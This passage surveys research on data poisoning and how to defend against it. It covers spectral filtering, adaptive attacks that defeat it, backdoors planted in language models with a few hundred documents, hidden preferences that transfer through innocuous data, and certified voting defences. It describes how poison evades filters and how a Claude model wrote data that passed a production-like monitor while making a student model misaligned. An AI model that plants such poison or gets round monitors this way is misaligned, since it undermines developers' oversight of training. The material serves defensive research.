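4. Score each example by *τ*ᵢ = ((*R*(*x*ᵢ) − *R̄*) · *v*)².
5. Delete the highest-scoring examples, 1.5 times as many as the largest number of poisoned examples expected, and train a new network on the rest.

If a share *ε* of a class is poison, and the average representations of poison and clean data are a distance *Δ* apart, the difference adds *ε*(1 − *ε*)*Δ*² to the variance along the line between them. When this is large enough, *v* points roughly along that line and the poison gets high scores. Tran and colleagues proved that the two groups are separable if

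*Δ*² ≥ 6*σ*² / *ε*

where *σ*² limits the variance within each group in any direction. With *σ* = 1, the guarantee requires a distance of about 11 when 5 per cent of the class is poison, and about 24 when 1 per cent is. Smaller amounts of poison are therefore harder to detect with certainty.

In 16 tests on CIFAR-10, poison equal to 5 or 10 per cent of a class gave backdoor success rates of 74 to nearly 100 per cent before filtering. The filter removed all the poison in nine tests and, in the worst case, left 57 of 250 poisoned images. After retraining, the trigger produced the attacker's label at most about one percentage point more often than in a network trained on clean data. The filter also worked when cats and dogs were merged into a single "pets" class, leaving at most six poisoned images in any test. However, the defender has to guess the amount of poison in advance, and the filter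 deletes images even from classes that contain no poison.

*SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021) addresses cases where the poison's signature is too weak to determine the direction *v*. Suppose clean representations have a variance of 100 in one direction and 1 in another, and 5 per cent of the examples are poison, shifted by 5 units in the second direction. The shift raises the variance in that direction from 1 to about 2.2, still far below 100, so spectral signatures would use the wrong direction. SPECTRE estimates the mean and variance of the clean data with methods that resist outliers, then rescales the data so that clean examples vary equally in every direction. The variances become 1 and 2.2, and the poison now determines the direction the filter uses.

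The resistance to outliers matters because rescaling the example data by its ordinary variance, poison included, would give both directions a variance of 1 and remove the signal. *Towards a Defense Against Federated Backdoor Attacks Under Continuous Training* (2022) proves that filtering can fail without rescaling, or with rescaling based on ordinary estimates.

### Poison that resembles clean data inside the network

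Some poison has no strong signature. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) applied the spectral filter to the class known to contain the poison, where 100 of the 800 images were poisoned. The filter flagged 135 images, but for most pairs of classes these included none of the poison, and for one pair they included almost half.

Other attackers try to remove the signature. In 2020, Tan and Shokri designed an attack that makes poisoned and clean examples similar inside the network, but their attacker controls the whole training process. That is realistic when a developer downloads a finished model, but not when the developer trains on data from others. Qi, Xie and colleagues showed in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses* (2022) that an attacker who controls only a few training examples can also defeat these filters. Their poison prevents the network from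 relying on the trigger alone, so the poisoned images no longer form a distinct group.

They tested four filters on CIFAR-10, using 150 mislabelled images with the trigger. The fourth filter, SCAn, also looks for separate groups within a class. The table compares six earlier attacks with the two adaptive ones, Adap-Blend and Adap-Patch. Its last two columns give the backdoor's success rate after filtering and retraining.

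| Filter | Poison removed, earlier attacks (%) | Poison removed, Adap-Blend (%) | Poison removed, Adap-Patch (%) | Success after filtering, Adap-Blend (%) | Success after filtering, Adap-Patch (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 76.5 | 97.5 |
| Activation clustering | 0–100 | 0 | 0 | 76.0 | 97.5 |
| Spectral signatures | 54–98 | 13.3 | 10.0 | 62.0 | 93.1 |
| SCAn | 0–100 | 0 | 0 | 78.2 | 97.5 |
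| SPECTRE | 96–100 | 6.9 | 0 | 69.0 | 94.8 |

SPECTRE removed nearly all the poison from every earlier attack but almost none from the adaptive ones. The adaptive attacks became much easier to detect when the attacker used around 1,000 poisoned images, because the network then learned a strong signal for the trigger anyway. Qi and colleagues also found that poisoned and clean representations still differed slightly, but they used labels showing which images were poisoned, which a defender does not have.

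### Backdoors and natural features

Khaddaj and colleagues argue that no detector can reliably find backdoors without some assumption about the clean data or the attack. Methods from classical statistics can remove planted outliers because they rely on the genuine data following a known kind of distribution, such as a bell curve, but nobody has a comparable description of natural images.

To show why this matters, they pasted hats onto some of the cat pictures in ImageNet. The labels were still correct and the images fairly plausible, but adding a hat to a picture of something else pushed the trained model towards "cat". A detector would have to flag these hats as poison while ignoring other accessories that happen to be common in one class. Some triggers exist without an attacker. Adding a tennis ball to a picture can make a model trained on unaltered ImageNet data classify it as "tennis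 ball", and earlier work found that antlers have a similar effect on CIFAR-10 models, which then tend to predict "deer". Such features can be exploited to cause harm, but the training images that contain them are neither anomalous nor malicious.

Each existing defence relies on an assumption and fails when an attack violates it. Filters such as SPECTRE assume that poisoned and clean data have separable representations inside the network. Other defences assume that the trigger is small or has a certain shape, which is not true of hats used as triggers. A third group assumes that training on poisoned data doesn't improve accuracy on clean data, but this may not hold when the poisoned images have correct labels. Certified methods that partition the training data and combine models by voting assume that common features are enough for good accuracy.

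Khaddaj and colleagues propose a different assumption, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. Let *g*(*k*) be the model's average output on held-out examples with a feature when its training set contains *k* examples with that feature. The strength of the feature is the effect of adding one more:

*s*(*k*) = *g*(*k* + 1) − *g*(*k*)

For a successful backdoor, *g* must start low, because the trigger has no effect before the attack, and end high, so it must rise steeply somewhere in between. If another equally common feature were stronger, it would make a better trigger, and there would be no reason for a defence to single out the planted one.

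The researchers estimated these strengths by training 100,000 small networks for each experiment, each on a random part of the data. They then searched for the group of examples that most strengthened one another's predictions and in most tests deleted the top-scoring 10 per cent. The table shows percentage accuracy on CIFAR-10 images that carry the trigger, for four of their eight attacks, where low accuracy means the backdoor works.

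| Defence | False labels, 1.5% poison | False labels, 5% poison | Correct labels, 1.5% poison | Correct labels, 5% poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.9 | 12.9 | 75.6 | 41.9 |
| Activation clustering | 19.7 | 12.9 | 82.8 | 51.1 |
| Spectral signatures | 31.0 | 13.6 | 85.4 | 85.6 |
| SPECTRE | 20.2 | – | 80.7 | 51.2 |
| Inverse self-paced learning | 86.2 | 85.8 | 85.9 | 86.1 |
| Strongest feature | 85.1 | 83.1 | 83.7 | 84.8 |

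Inverse self-paced learning, which assumes that poison does not help accuracy on clean data, did slightly better on these four attacks, but on another it reached only 71 per cent, compared with 85 per cent for the new method. Deleting so much data lowered the new method's accuracy on ordinary images by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points. SPECTRE did far worse here than in Qi and colleagues' tests of earlier attacks. The two studies used different networks and amounts of poison, so a detection rate from one set of experiments may not hold in another.

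The new assumption can fail too. In the second attack in the table, half the training set already contained so much poison that adding more made no difference, so the trigger's measured strength was almost zero. The researchers fixed this by training on 30 per cent of the data instead of 50, but they diagnosed the problem using images they knew to be poisoned. Every dataset also has a strongest feature, even if nobody has attacked it. Khaddaj and colleagues give pictures of a rare dog breed as an example of a strong feature, so on clean data the method might delete the examples the model most needs.

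### Recent comparisons

In newer tests, detection rates again vary widely between attacks. *RPP* (2026), which proposes a rival method, compares older detectors on ten attacks. The table gives the percentage of poisoned examples each detector found and, after the slash, the percentage of clean examples it wrongly flagged.

| Attack | Activation clustering | Spectral signatures |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 97.8 / 2.8 | 93.1 / 5.6 |
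| WaNet | 23.1 / 10.6 | 59.6 / 8.8 |
| Sleeper Agent | 45.6 / 17.9 | 61.3 / 5.1 |
| Narcissus | 9.3 / 26.7 | 12.1 / 8.5 |

Even the good results involve many false alarms. Suppose 500 of 50,000 training examples are poisoned. At the detection and false-alarm rates for BadNets, one of the simplest backdoor attacks, spectral signatures would remove about 466 poisoned examples and 2,770 clean ones, or about six clean examples for each poisoned one. If the clean examples removed are mostly rare ones, the model could become less accurate on similar cases without much change in its overall accuracy.

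In the same comparison, spectral signatures found 84 per cent of the poison from Adap-Blend and 86 per cent from Adap-Patch, compared with 13 and 10 per cent in Qi and colleagues' tests. A larger amount of poison could explain the difference, since Qi and colleagues found that using more poison made their attacks easier to detect. An adaptive attack may therefore look weak only because a later test uses it outside the conditions it was designed for.

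General-purpose outlier detectors do no better on tables of data. *CatBack* (2025), which introduces a backdoor attack on such data, tested two popular detectors on two datasets. Isolation Forest, which looks for examples that a few random splits can separate from the rest, found none of the poisoned examples. DBSCAN, which looks for examples outside dense groups, scored at most 0.02 on a scale where 1 means finding all the poison with no false alarms.

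Few papers in this research use harder image collections yet. Only about a fifth of those that Abad and colleagues reviewed used ImageNet. Researchers have also extended the spectral score beyond images. For example, *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies it to models of program code.

Many newer detectors need examples known to be clean as well as the suspect dataset. *SCR* (2026) compares its own method with eight others, including SPECTRE, on three datasets and twelve attacks. Its own method and six of the eight others need clean examples, and the comparison supplies 30 per class. That requires checking only 300 images for CIFAR-10, but 30,000 for a collection with 1,000 classes. Someone has to verify those images by a method that does not depend on the filter, and a person checking them by eye could easily miss poison with correct labels and a faint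 trigger.

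## Screening the training data of language models

The filters described so far mostly compare each example with others that carry the same label, but most of a language model's training data has no labels. In *pretraining*, the model learns to predict the next *token* (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text. In *fine-tuning*, developers train it further on a smaller set of prompts and answers, for example to make it follow instructions. Many prompts can be answered well in many different ways, so there is no class centre from which to measure how unusual an answer is. An attacker can also word the same harmful content in many ways.

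Nobody can read all of a language model's training data. By a common rule of thumb, a model with 13 billion parameters needs about 260 billion tokens, which would take one person more than a thousand years to read. Developers also control few of their data suppliers. Pretraining text comes mainly from the public web, and fine-tuning data often comes from outside contractors. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5 per cent of Wikipedia's tokens. That would be about 0.27 per cent of Dolma, a typical pretraining collection. Other language models are now suppliers too, because they write training examples, filter text and grade answers (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026, *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*).

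### When a few hundred documents are enough

Earlier studies of pretraining assumed that the attacker controls a fixed percentage of the data, such as 0.1 per cent. That would make larger models harder to poison, because they train on more text and the attacker would have to supply more poisoned text. Souly and colleagues tested this by pretraining 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training text to plant a backdoor that makes the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

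The backdoor failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035 per cent of the training tokens for a 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016 per cent for the largest. The number of poisoned examples also mattered much more than their share when the researchers planted a backdoor that switches the model's language from English to German, and when they fine-tuned models to answer harmful requests after a trigger. In the fine-tuning tests, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly changed the attack's success rate.

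Filters that expect poison to make up a noticeable fraction of the data have a serious problem when the poisoned documents contain only 420,000 of 260 billion tokens. The filters that Koh and colleagues tested deleted 5 per cent of each class. At that rate, a developer would delete 13 billion tokens to remove those 420,000. Even a filter that caught all the poison and wrongly flagged only one clean token in 1,000 would delete about 600 clean tokens for each poisoned one.

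Such a small group also adds almost nothing to the variation that the spectral signatures defence measures. Tran and colleagues' guarantee requires the poisoned and clean averages to be about 11 units apart when 5 per cent of a class is poison, but about 1,900 units apart when 0.00016 per cent is. The filter might still work at smaller distances, but the defender would have no proof that it does.

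A filter also has to catch nearly every poisoned document. If 2,500 got into the training data and the filter removed 90 per cent of them, the remaining 250 would still be enough to create the backdoor.

These experiments did not test any filter, and one might easily have caught the gibberish documents, because each contained a long run of random tokens. The backdoors were also simple, and more complicated behaviour may need more poisoned examples. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor, at a rate that depended on how the researchers had mixed in the poison. The researchers did not test whether backdoors from pretraining survive the safety training that developers normally do afterwards.

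Larger models may be easier to poison during fine-tuning as well. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* compared 24 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and found the larger ones significantly more susceptible.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Gibberish is visible in the text, but Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that a model can also pick up a trait from data with no apparent connection to it. They called this *subliminal learning*. They told a "teacher" model to love owls and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then discarded every answer that contained anything but numbers and fine-tuned a "student" model on the rest. The student often came to prefer owls too. A filter that looked for mentions of owls would have found nothing to remove.

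The effect depended on the teacher and student starting from the same pretrained model, called the *base model*. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the preference barely passed to the student when OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the data and the student came from Alibaba's Qwen family.

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, offer a possible reason. In two open models, they found that the trait passed mainly as a single direction in the model's internal values. Separately trained models can arrange these values differently, which Gupta and colleagues argued is why some image attacks fail to transfer. A direction that represents owls in one model may therefore have no particular meaning in another.

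If hidden signals work only between closely related models, a developer can block them without having to detect them. The developer could have a model from an unrelated family write the training data, or rewrite data from elsewhere. This applies the argument for model diversity to training, with the teacher as the surrogate and the student as the target.

Regularisation often helped when Demontis and colleagues poisoned small classifiers, but it made a teacher model's preference more likely to pass to its students in experiments by Feng and colleagues. They fine-tuned the students on 25,800 number sequences from a teacher model with a preference for cats. Students named the cat as their favourite animal 3 per cent of the time when training could change all their parameters freely, and 87 per cent of the time when it could change them only through a very small adapter, which restricts training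 to simple changes. Penalising the size of the changes also strengthened the effect in larger adapters. Feng and colleagues suggest that this happens because a preference for an animal is a simple change to a model, and regularisation favours simple changes.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributed the effect to such adapters (LoRA is the usual kind). Feng and colleagues dispute this because, with 500,000 sequences, the preference also passed strongly to students trained by updating all their parameters. A developer who sees no effect in a small trial may therefore see one in a larger training run.

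### Preferences that cross model families

Draganov and colleagues (February 2026, later revised) found that switching to a student model unrelated to the teacher, the model that wrote the poisoned data, is not a reliable defence. The teacher, either Google's Gemma 3 or OpenAI's GPT-4.1, wrote short answers to everyday instructions. These looked harmless but made students trained on them favour Catholicism, Stalin, Ronald Reagan or the United Kingdom. The study used four students from three developers, and the preference passed in nearly all combinations, including those where teacher and student came from different model families.

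The researchers tried eleven ways of cleaning the data, including a control that removed a random tenth of it. Two filters looked for unusual word frequencies, and two used a language model as a judge. Each pair had an ordinary version and an "informed" version, designed with knowledge of the attack. The informed judge was given a full description of the attack, including which preference the data was meant to instil. Another defence used a language model to paraphrase every answer. Four were general outlier filters, including spectral signatures and SPECTRE, applied to numerical summaries of the text. The last was a classifier trained on samples of the poison.

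The word-frequency filter and the judge each caught 100 per cent of the poisoned samples in an ordinary backdoor, where those samples contained an odd trigger word. Neither flagged more than 6 per cent of the samples with hidden preferences, even in the informed version. The ordinary versions flagged 3.6 and 7.8 per cent of clean data, so a flag was almost no evidence of poison. In a separate test, however, a judge given the codebook for a set of 1,035 answers with hidden meanings found all of them and flagged none of the 1,035 ordinary answers mixed in.

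The table shows how often, in per cent, GPT-4.1 mini named the favoured person, religion or country after training on data from Gemma 3. Models trained on clean data almost never did so.

| Defence | United Kingdom | Stalin | Reagan | Catholicism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random removal of a tenth (control) | 36 | 59 | 78 | 66 |
| Word frequencies, informed | 34 | 57 | 84 | 68 |
| Judge, informed | 32 | 55 | 68 | 46 |
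| Paraphrasing | 52 | 22 | 24 | 32 |
| Isolation Forest | 32 | 76 | 68 | 50 |
| Activation clustering | 30 | 49 | 64 | 56 |
| SPECTRE | 36 | 57 | 82 | 56 |
| Spectral signatures | 36 | 65 | 78 | 72 |
| Classifier trained on the poison | 36 | 0 | 56 | 34 |

Each figure comes from 50 versions of a question about the model's favourite, so differences of several points could be due to chance. Paraphrasing had the clearest effect across the four targets, lowering the average from 60 per cent to about 33, and from 57 to 39 on the larger GPT-4.1. But it did not reliably remove the preference, and the preference for the United Kingdom was stronger after paraphrasing than in the control. The classifier stopped one of the four cases. Although it was trained on the same four preferences, which a real defender would not know in advance, it identified only about 30 per cent of samples correctly, compared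 with 20 per cent for random guessing among its five classes.

Researchers disagree about how hidden these preferences are. According to Feng and colleagues, follow-up work found subtle traces of the preference that people and language models could often identify by reading the data. Other researchers attribute the transfer between model families to these traces. If they are right, these results do not contradict the original finding about number sequences, which contain no such wording. However, Feng and colleagues also found weak transfer between base models with numbers.

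The explanation matters to a defender because traces too faint to identify any single answer as poisoned might still be detectable across thousands of answers. A developer could then reject the whole dataset without knowing which answers caused the harm. Draganov and colleagues did not formally test whether human reviewers could detect the poison.

The strength of the attack also varied greatly. In three further models, the poisoned data produced the preference for Reagan in 6, 74 and 96 per cent of answers, and the preference for Catholicism in 38, 40 and 12 per cent. Most of the datasets contained only poisoned answers, which would be realistic if one supplier wrote the whole set but not if the developer mixed data from many sources. The attack worked much better with open-ended prompts, and the researchers tested it only on short answers.

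*Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested screening against an adaptive attacker. A Claude model wrote training data meant to pass a monitor similar to those Anthropic uses in production. Given enough attempts, Claude produced data that passed the monitor and still made a small research model misaligned.

### Number or share?

For hidden preferences, Draganov and colleagues found that the share of poisoned examples in the training set mattered, not their number. Poisoning 2,000 of 5,000 examples had about the same effect as poisoning 4,000 of 10,000. Souly and colleagues had earlier found that the number mattered, and *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning*, a post on the Draganov experiments, describes the new result as complicating that finding.

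Triggers may explain part of the difference. A model with a backdoor can fit all the clean examples and still misbehave when the trigger appears, because the clean examples do not contain it. A general preference is not tied to a trigger, so clean answers to similar prompts work against it. Nobody has shown that this is the reason, and the experiments also differed in the models, the kind of training and the behaviour they planted.

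If an attack's success depends on the poisoned share of the training data, a developer can weaken it by mixing data from many suppliers and limiting how much each contributes. The same limit would hardly help against a backdoor that needs only 250 documents. In the largest training set, a cap of 0.01 per cent of the tokens per supplier would still admit about 60 times as much text as those documents contained.

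*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found that poisoned data with little effect on its own can create a hidden backdoor once developers add clean, contrasting data. Testing a suspect dataset in isolation can therefore miss the danger.

The same number or share of harmful examples can have different effects depending on which examples they are. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), training on one selection of 5 per cent of a harmful dataset made a model misaligned up to 60 per cent of the time, while training on a different 5 per cent did so only 20 per cent of the time.

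### Recording where the data came from

A developer who cannot tell whether a sample is poisoned may still know who supplied it. *Provenance records* list where each item came from, such as the website and download date, the contractor, or the model that generated it. A developer can use them to refuse data from unknown suppliers, limit each supplier's share of the data, and remove everything from a supplier who later turns out to be malicious. Draganov and colleagues recommend such records alongside other checks, but did not test them.

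The approach assumes that the records are accurate and that trusted sources supply clean data. The estimate for Wikipedia shows how the second assumption can fail. If an attacker altered an article shortly before the developer downloaded it, the record would correctly name a reputable source for poisoned text.

Research at Google DeepMind gives some indirect evidence for keeping records. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, report that filtering fine-tuning data for unwanted traits often works surprisingly poorly even when nobody planted them. They studied negative emotion, confusion about the date and a tendency to blackmail in a contrived test. For some small sets of prompts, leaving the prompts out of training did not remove the date confusion or the blackmail, but having a different model write the answers did. Negative emotion depended less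 on which model wrote the answers. A record of which model wrote each answer would let developers try this remedy, but it would not be enough against data like that of Draganov and colleagues, which also worked across model families.

### Comparing the model with another

A developer can also leave the data alone and check the model's output against a second model that trained on other data. In *CleanGen*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2024) do this one token at a time, while the model is writing. They assume that a backdoor makes the model unusually confident in the attacker's chosen content, and that a model without the backdoor would find that content unlikely. Each token gets a suspicion score:

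*s* = probability under the suspect model / probability under the reference model

If *s* is at least 20, the defence replaces the token with one chosen by the reference model. For example, if the suspect model gives a token a probability of 0.9 and the reference model gives it 0.01, *s* is 90 and the defence replaces the token. The reference model can be less capable than the suspect model, because the defence replaced fewer than 5 per cent of tokens on ordinary requests.

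The table gives the success rates of five existing backdoor attacks, in per cent, and compares CleanGen with further fine-tuning on clean data.

| Behaviour after the trigger | No defence | Clean fine-tuning | CleanGen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slanted opinions | 35 | 26 | 2 |
| Inserted code | 45 | 38 | 0 |
| Favouring a brand | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Harmful answers, several turns | 65 | 76 | 2 |
| Harmful answers, single turn | 77 | 12 | 3 |

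Clean fine-tuning removed one backdoor completely but left three others largely intact. CleanGen nearly eliminated all five. It had little effect on the quality of ordinary answers and took on average 1.3 times as long to generate each token. Even when the reference model contained a backdoor from a different attack, at most 5 per cent of attacks succeeded.

The defence requires that the same attacker has not poisoned both models. In these tests, only the suspect model's fine-tuning data was poisoned. The requirement is less certain to hold for poison on the public web, because two developers may train on the same pages. Choosing a reference model from another company does not guarantee that it is free of the same poison, as models from different companies already share many of their ordinary mistakes.

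The five attacks all predate CleanGen, so the results don't show how it would perform against an adaptive attacker. They also don't show whether it can detect a mild general preference. Suppose a poisoned model names the United Kingdom as its favourite country 60 per cent of the time and the reference model does so 15 per cent of the time. If the name is a single token, its score is 4, which is below every threshold that Li and colleagues tried.

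### Examining the trained model

The defender has an advantage in poisoning because the attacker has to commit to the data first, and checks after training make use of this. The simplest check is to question the model, which works only if the questions elicit the planted behaviour.

Draganov and colleagues tried several such audits on Gemma 3 models. In one, they asked direct questions about preferences and used another model to judge the answers. This flagged a problem in 100 per cent of evaluations of a model poisoned to favour Reagan, compared with 30 per cent for an unpoisoned model. Petri, an automated tool that uses one language model to question the model being tested and another to assess the conversation, barely distinguished the poisoned model from the unpoisoned one. Direct questions worked much less well on a model with a backdoor that made it favour Catholicism only when the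 prompt mentioned Reagan.

Auditors are unlikely to find a trigger by chance, because even a close guess may reveal nothing unusual. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, backdoored models usually behaved normally when the prompt contained a phrase similar to the trigger.

Draganov and colleagues suggest comparing a model's internal values before and after fine-tuning to see what the data has changed, which might avoid the need to guess the trigger. This assumes that the planted behaviour leaves a recognisable trace even when it is inactive, and that the developer has a trustworthy earlier version of the model. If the pretraining data was already poisoned, both versions may have the planted behaviour.

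A developer can also test suspect data by first training a trial model on it. Feng and colleagues' results imply that the trial should use the same training method and amount of data as the real run. The trial should also include the other data planned for the final mixture, because contrasting clean data can activate poison that is harmless alone. For a large model, a faithful trial could therefore need nearly as much compute as the real run.

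## Limiting how much a few poisoned examples can change

In a certified defence against poisoning, the developer trains the model in a way that lets them prove that a given number of poisoned examples cannot change a prediction, whatever those examples contain. Unlike a filter or an audit, this does not involve looking for poison.

### Splitting the data and voting

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, introduced the method on which most later work builds. It has three steps:

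1. Assign each training example to one of *k* parts by a fixed rule that depends only on the example itself. For images, Levine and Feizi added up the pixel values and took the remainder after dividing by *k*.
2. Train a separate model on each part.
3. Show a new input to all *k* models and return the class with the most votes.

The rule that assigns each example to a part must ignore the other examples. If the developer assigned examples to parts in order, one extra example at the front would move all the others into different parts. Training must also be repeatable, so the developer sorts the examples and fixes the random numbers to ensure that a model whose part has not changed is exactly the same after retraining.

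Adding or removing one example therefore changes one part, one model and at most one vote. At worst, that vote moves from the winning class to the runner-up, which narrows the lead by two. If the winner has *a* votes and the runner-up *b*, then after *m* insertions or removals

lead ≥ *a* − *b* − 2*m*

and the prediction cannot change while *m* is less than (*a* − *b*)/2.

Suppose 250 models give 140 votes to "cat" and 90 to "dog". After 24 insertions, "cat" still leads by at least 116 to 114. A 25th could produce a tie at 115, which a fixed order of the classes would break. Altering an existing example counts as two changes, because the altered version may belong in a different part, so the same vote withstands 12 alterations.

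The certificate also holds if the training data already contains poison. It guarantees that training on any dataset within 24 insertions or removals of the current one gives the same answer. If the attacker inserted at most 24 examples, the clean dataset is one of these, so training on it would give the same answer, even if that answer is wrong.

### Why transfer between the models does not matter

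An ensemble built to resist evasion fails when its models share weaknesses, because the attacker shows the same altered input to all of them. In Deep Partition Aggregation, the models can have the same architecture and the same weaknesses, because they learn from separate data and each poisoned example reaches only one of them. The proof already assumes that one poisoned example is enough to control the vote of any model trained on it, and the attacker in the example above still needs 25 poisoned pictures in 25 different parts.

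The proof also covers backdoors if the trigger does not fool an ensemble trained on clean data, a condition that *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) states. If the trigger does fool that ensemble, the attacker has an ordinary evasion attack, and shared weaknesses matter again.

### What the certificates cover and what they cost

The table gives Levine and Feizi's results. The last column is the number of insertions or removals at which half the test images are still both correctly classified and certified.

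| Dataset | Parts | Images per part | Accuracy of one model (%) | Accuracy of the vote (%) | Changes tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 1,200 | 50 | 77.0 | 95.9 | 448 |
| MNIST digits | 3,000 | 20 | 49.5 | 93.4 | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 56.4 | 70.2 | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 35.2 | 55.7 | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 50 | 23.2 | 44.5 | – |

With *k* models, the certificate can cover at most *k*/2 changes, so a large certificate requires splitting the training set into many parts. But more parts leave fewer examples for each model. Models can learn to recognise digits from 50 images each, and the certificate for digits covers changes equal to 0.7 per cent of the training set. On CIFAR-10, the best median certificate covers nine changes among 50,000 images, while Qi and colleagues planted a backdoor there with 150. The defence that achieves this certificate is only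 70 per cent accurate, whereas good undefended networks exceed 95 per cent.

The loss comes mainly from training each model on little data. If the attacker can change only labels, the developer can safely train every model on all the images, but give each one only the labels from its own part of the data. Using this method with 1,000 parts, Levine and Feizi certified half the CIFAR-10 test images against 392 changed labels, with 89 per cent accuracy.

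These figures assume that the attacker can choose new poison for each test image. An attacker who must use the same poison for every image can do slightly less damage. For CIFAR-10 with 50 parts and one insertion, this restriction raises the certified share of images from 67.9 to 68.8 per cent.

### Tighter proofs

*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) obtained larger certificates by training more than one model on each example. The method splits the data into *k* × *d* small parts and trains *k* × *d* models, using each part in *d* of them. Each model is still trained on about 1/*k* of the data, but a poisoned example now reaches *d* models.

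The improvement comes from taking into account how those *d* models already vote. Suppose a poisoned example reaches *d* = 16 models, of which eight vote for the winner, six for the runner-up and two for other classes. The attacker can narrow the lead by two votes for each model that votes for the winner and by one for each that votes for one of the other classes, but gains nothing from those that already vote for the runner-up. The lead can therefore shrink by at most 18 votes, whereas the older proof in effect assumes 32.

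On CIFAR-10 with *k* = 50 and *d* = 32, the share of images certified against ten changes rose from 46.4 to 50.3 per cent, and accuracy without poison stayed at about 70 per cent, but this required training 1,600 models instead of 50. On MNIST, the largest gain was about three percentage points.

It is often far too pessimistic to assume that one example controls a model's vote. In *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026) calculate how many changed labels each model can withstand. If ten models vote eight to two, an attacker has to turn three of them to force a tie. Under the standard proof's assumption, three changed labels could do this, but if each model withstands 99, the attacker needs at least 300.

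With this information, an ensemble of ten models on CIFAR-10 had a median certificate up to 26.5 per cent larger than the standard certificate for 1,000 models. Splitting the data finely may be less necessary than the earlier results suggested. But the proof covers only attacks that change labels, and the exact calculation applies to an idealised network of infinite width. Mohgaonkar and colleagues describe a version for ordinary networks, but it relies on an existing method with loose bounds.

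### How much poison any learner can tolerate

Better proofs cannot extend a guarantee past the point where poisoning makes the task impossible. Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, proposed a formula for that point. Let *N* be the size of the training set, and *n* the smallest number of clean examples from which any learner can classify a given input reliably. They conjectured that no defence can tolerate more than *N*/*n* poisoned examples, up to a constant factor. Beyond that, an attacker who knows how clean data are distributed, and can both insert and remove examples, can make any learner do no better than guessing.

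If a task needs 500 of 50,000 examples, for instance, the limit is on the order of 100 poisoned examples. With that many in the set, a random sample of 500 contains one on average, so it may not provide the 500 clean examples the task needs.

A more general argument considers two possible data sources that require different answers on the same input but differ in only a small share *δ* of their examples. Any learner needs at least on the order of 1/*δ* examples to tell them apart, and an attacker can make one indistinguishable from the other by changing about *δN* of the *N* training examples. As *δ* shrinks, the learner therefore needs more clean data, while the attacker needs to change fewer examples. A full proof would also have to show that every task requiring many examples contains such a similar pair, and nobody has shown this.

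Wang and colleagues proved the conjecture in three simplified settings:

- The inputs already fall into perfectly separate groups, and the learner only has to find out which label belongs to which group.
- The inputs have nothing in common, so the learner has to memorise each label.
- Each class forms a round, bell-shaped cloud of points, and all the clouds have the same width.

If the conjecture is true, Deep Partition Aggregation is within a constant factor of the best possible defence. A developer can split *N* training examples into *N*/*n* parts, where *n* is just enough examples to learn from, and the certificate grows in proportion to *N*/*n*. Further progress would have to come mostly from models that learn from less data. In one test, giving each model more varied versions of its training images roughly doubled the certificates on CIFAR-10 and more than tripled them on a set of German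 traffic signs, with no loss of accuracy.

The constant factor could still make a large practical difference. The limit also applies to one input at a time. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) points out that it may overstate how much an attacker can lower a model's overall accuracy, because different inputs may require different poison.

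The finding that 250 documents can poison a language model of any size applies to ordinary training on all the data at once. Under the conjecture, a suitable defence could tolerate more poison in a larger dataset, provided the task does not need more clean examples as the dataset grows.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits each example's influence within a single model. Researchers developed it to stop a model from revealing whether its training data included a particular person. Training involves some randomness, and the definition requires that, for any possible outcome and any two datasets that differ in one example,

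probability with one dataset ≤ *e*^*ε* × probability with the other + *δ*

where *ε* and *δ* are small numbers that the developer chooses. If the outcome is "the trained model has a backdoor", the same inequality limits poisoning, as Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, observed.

With *m* poisoned examples, the factor becomes *e*^(*mε*), ignoring *δ*. If *ε* is 0.1 and a bad outcome has a 1 per cent probability on clean data, ten poisoned examples can raise that probability to at most 2.7 per cent. With 50, the bound exceeds 100 per cent, so it provides no guarantee.

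Differentially private training usually shortens any example's gradient that exceeds a set length, then adds random noise to the sum of the gradients. According to *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020), poisoned examples tend to have unusually long gradients that point in unusual directions. Shortening these gradients limits the effect of their length, and the noise reduces the effect of their direction.

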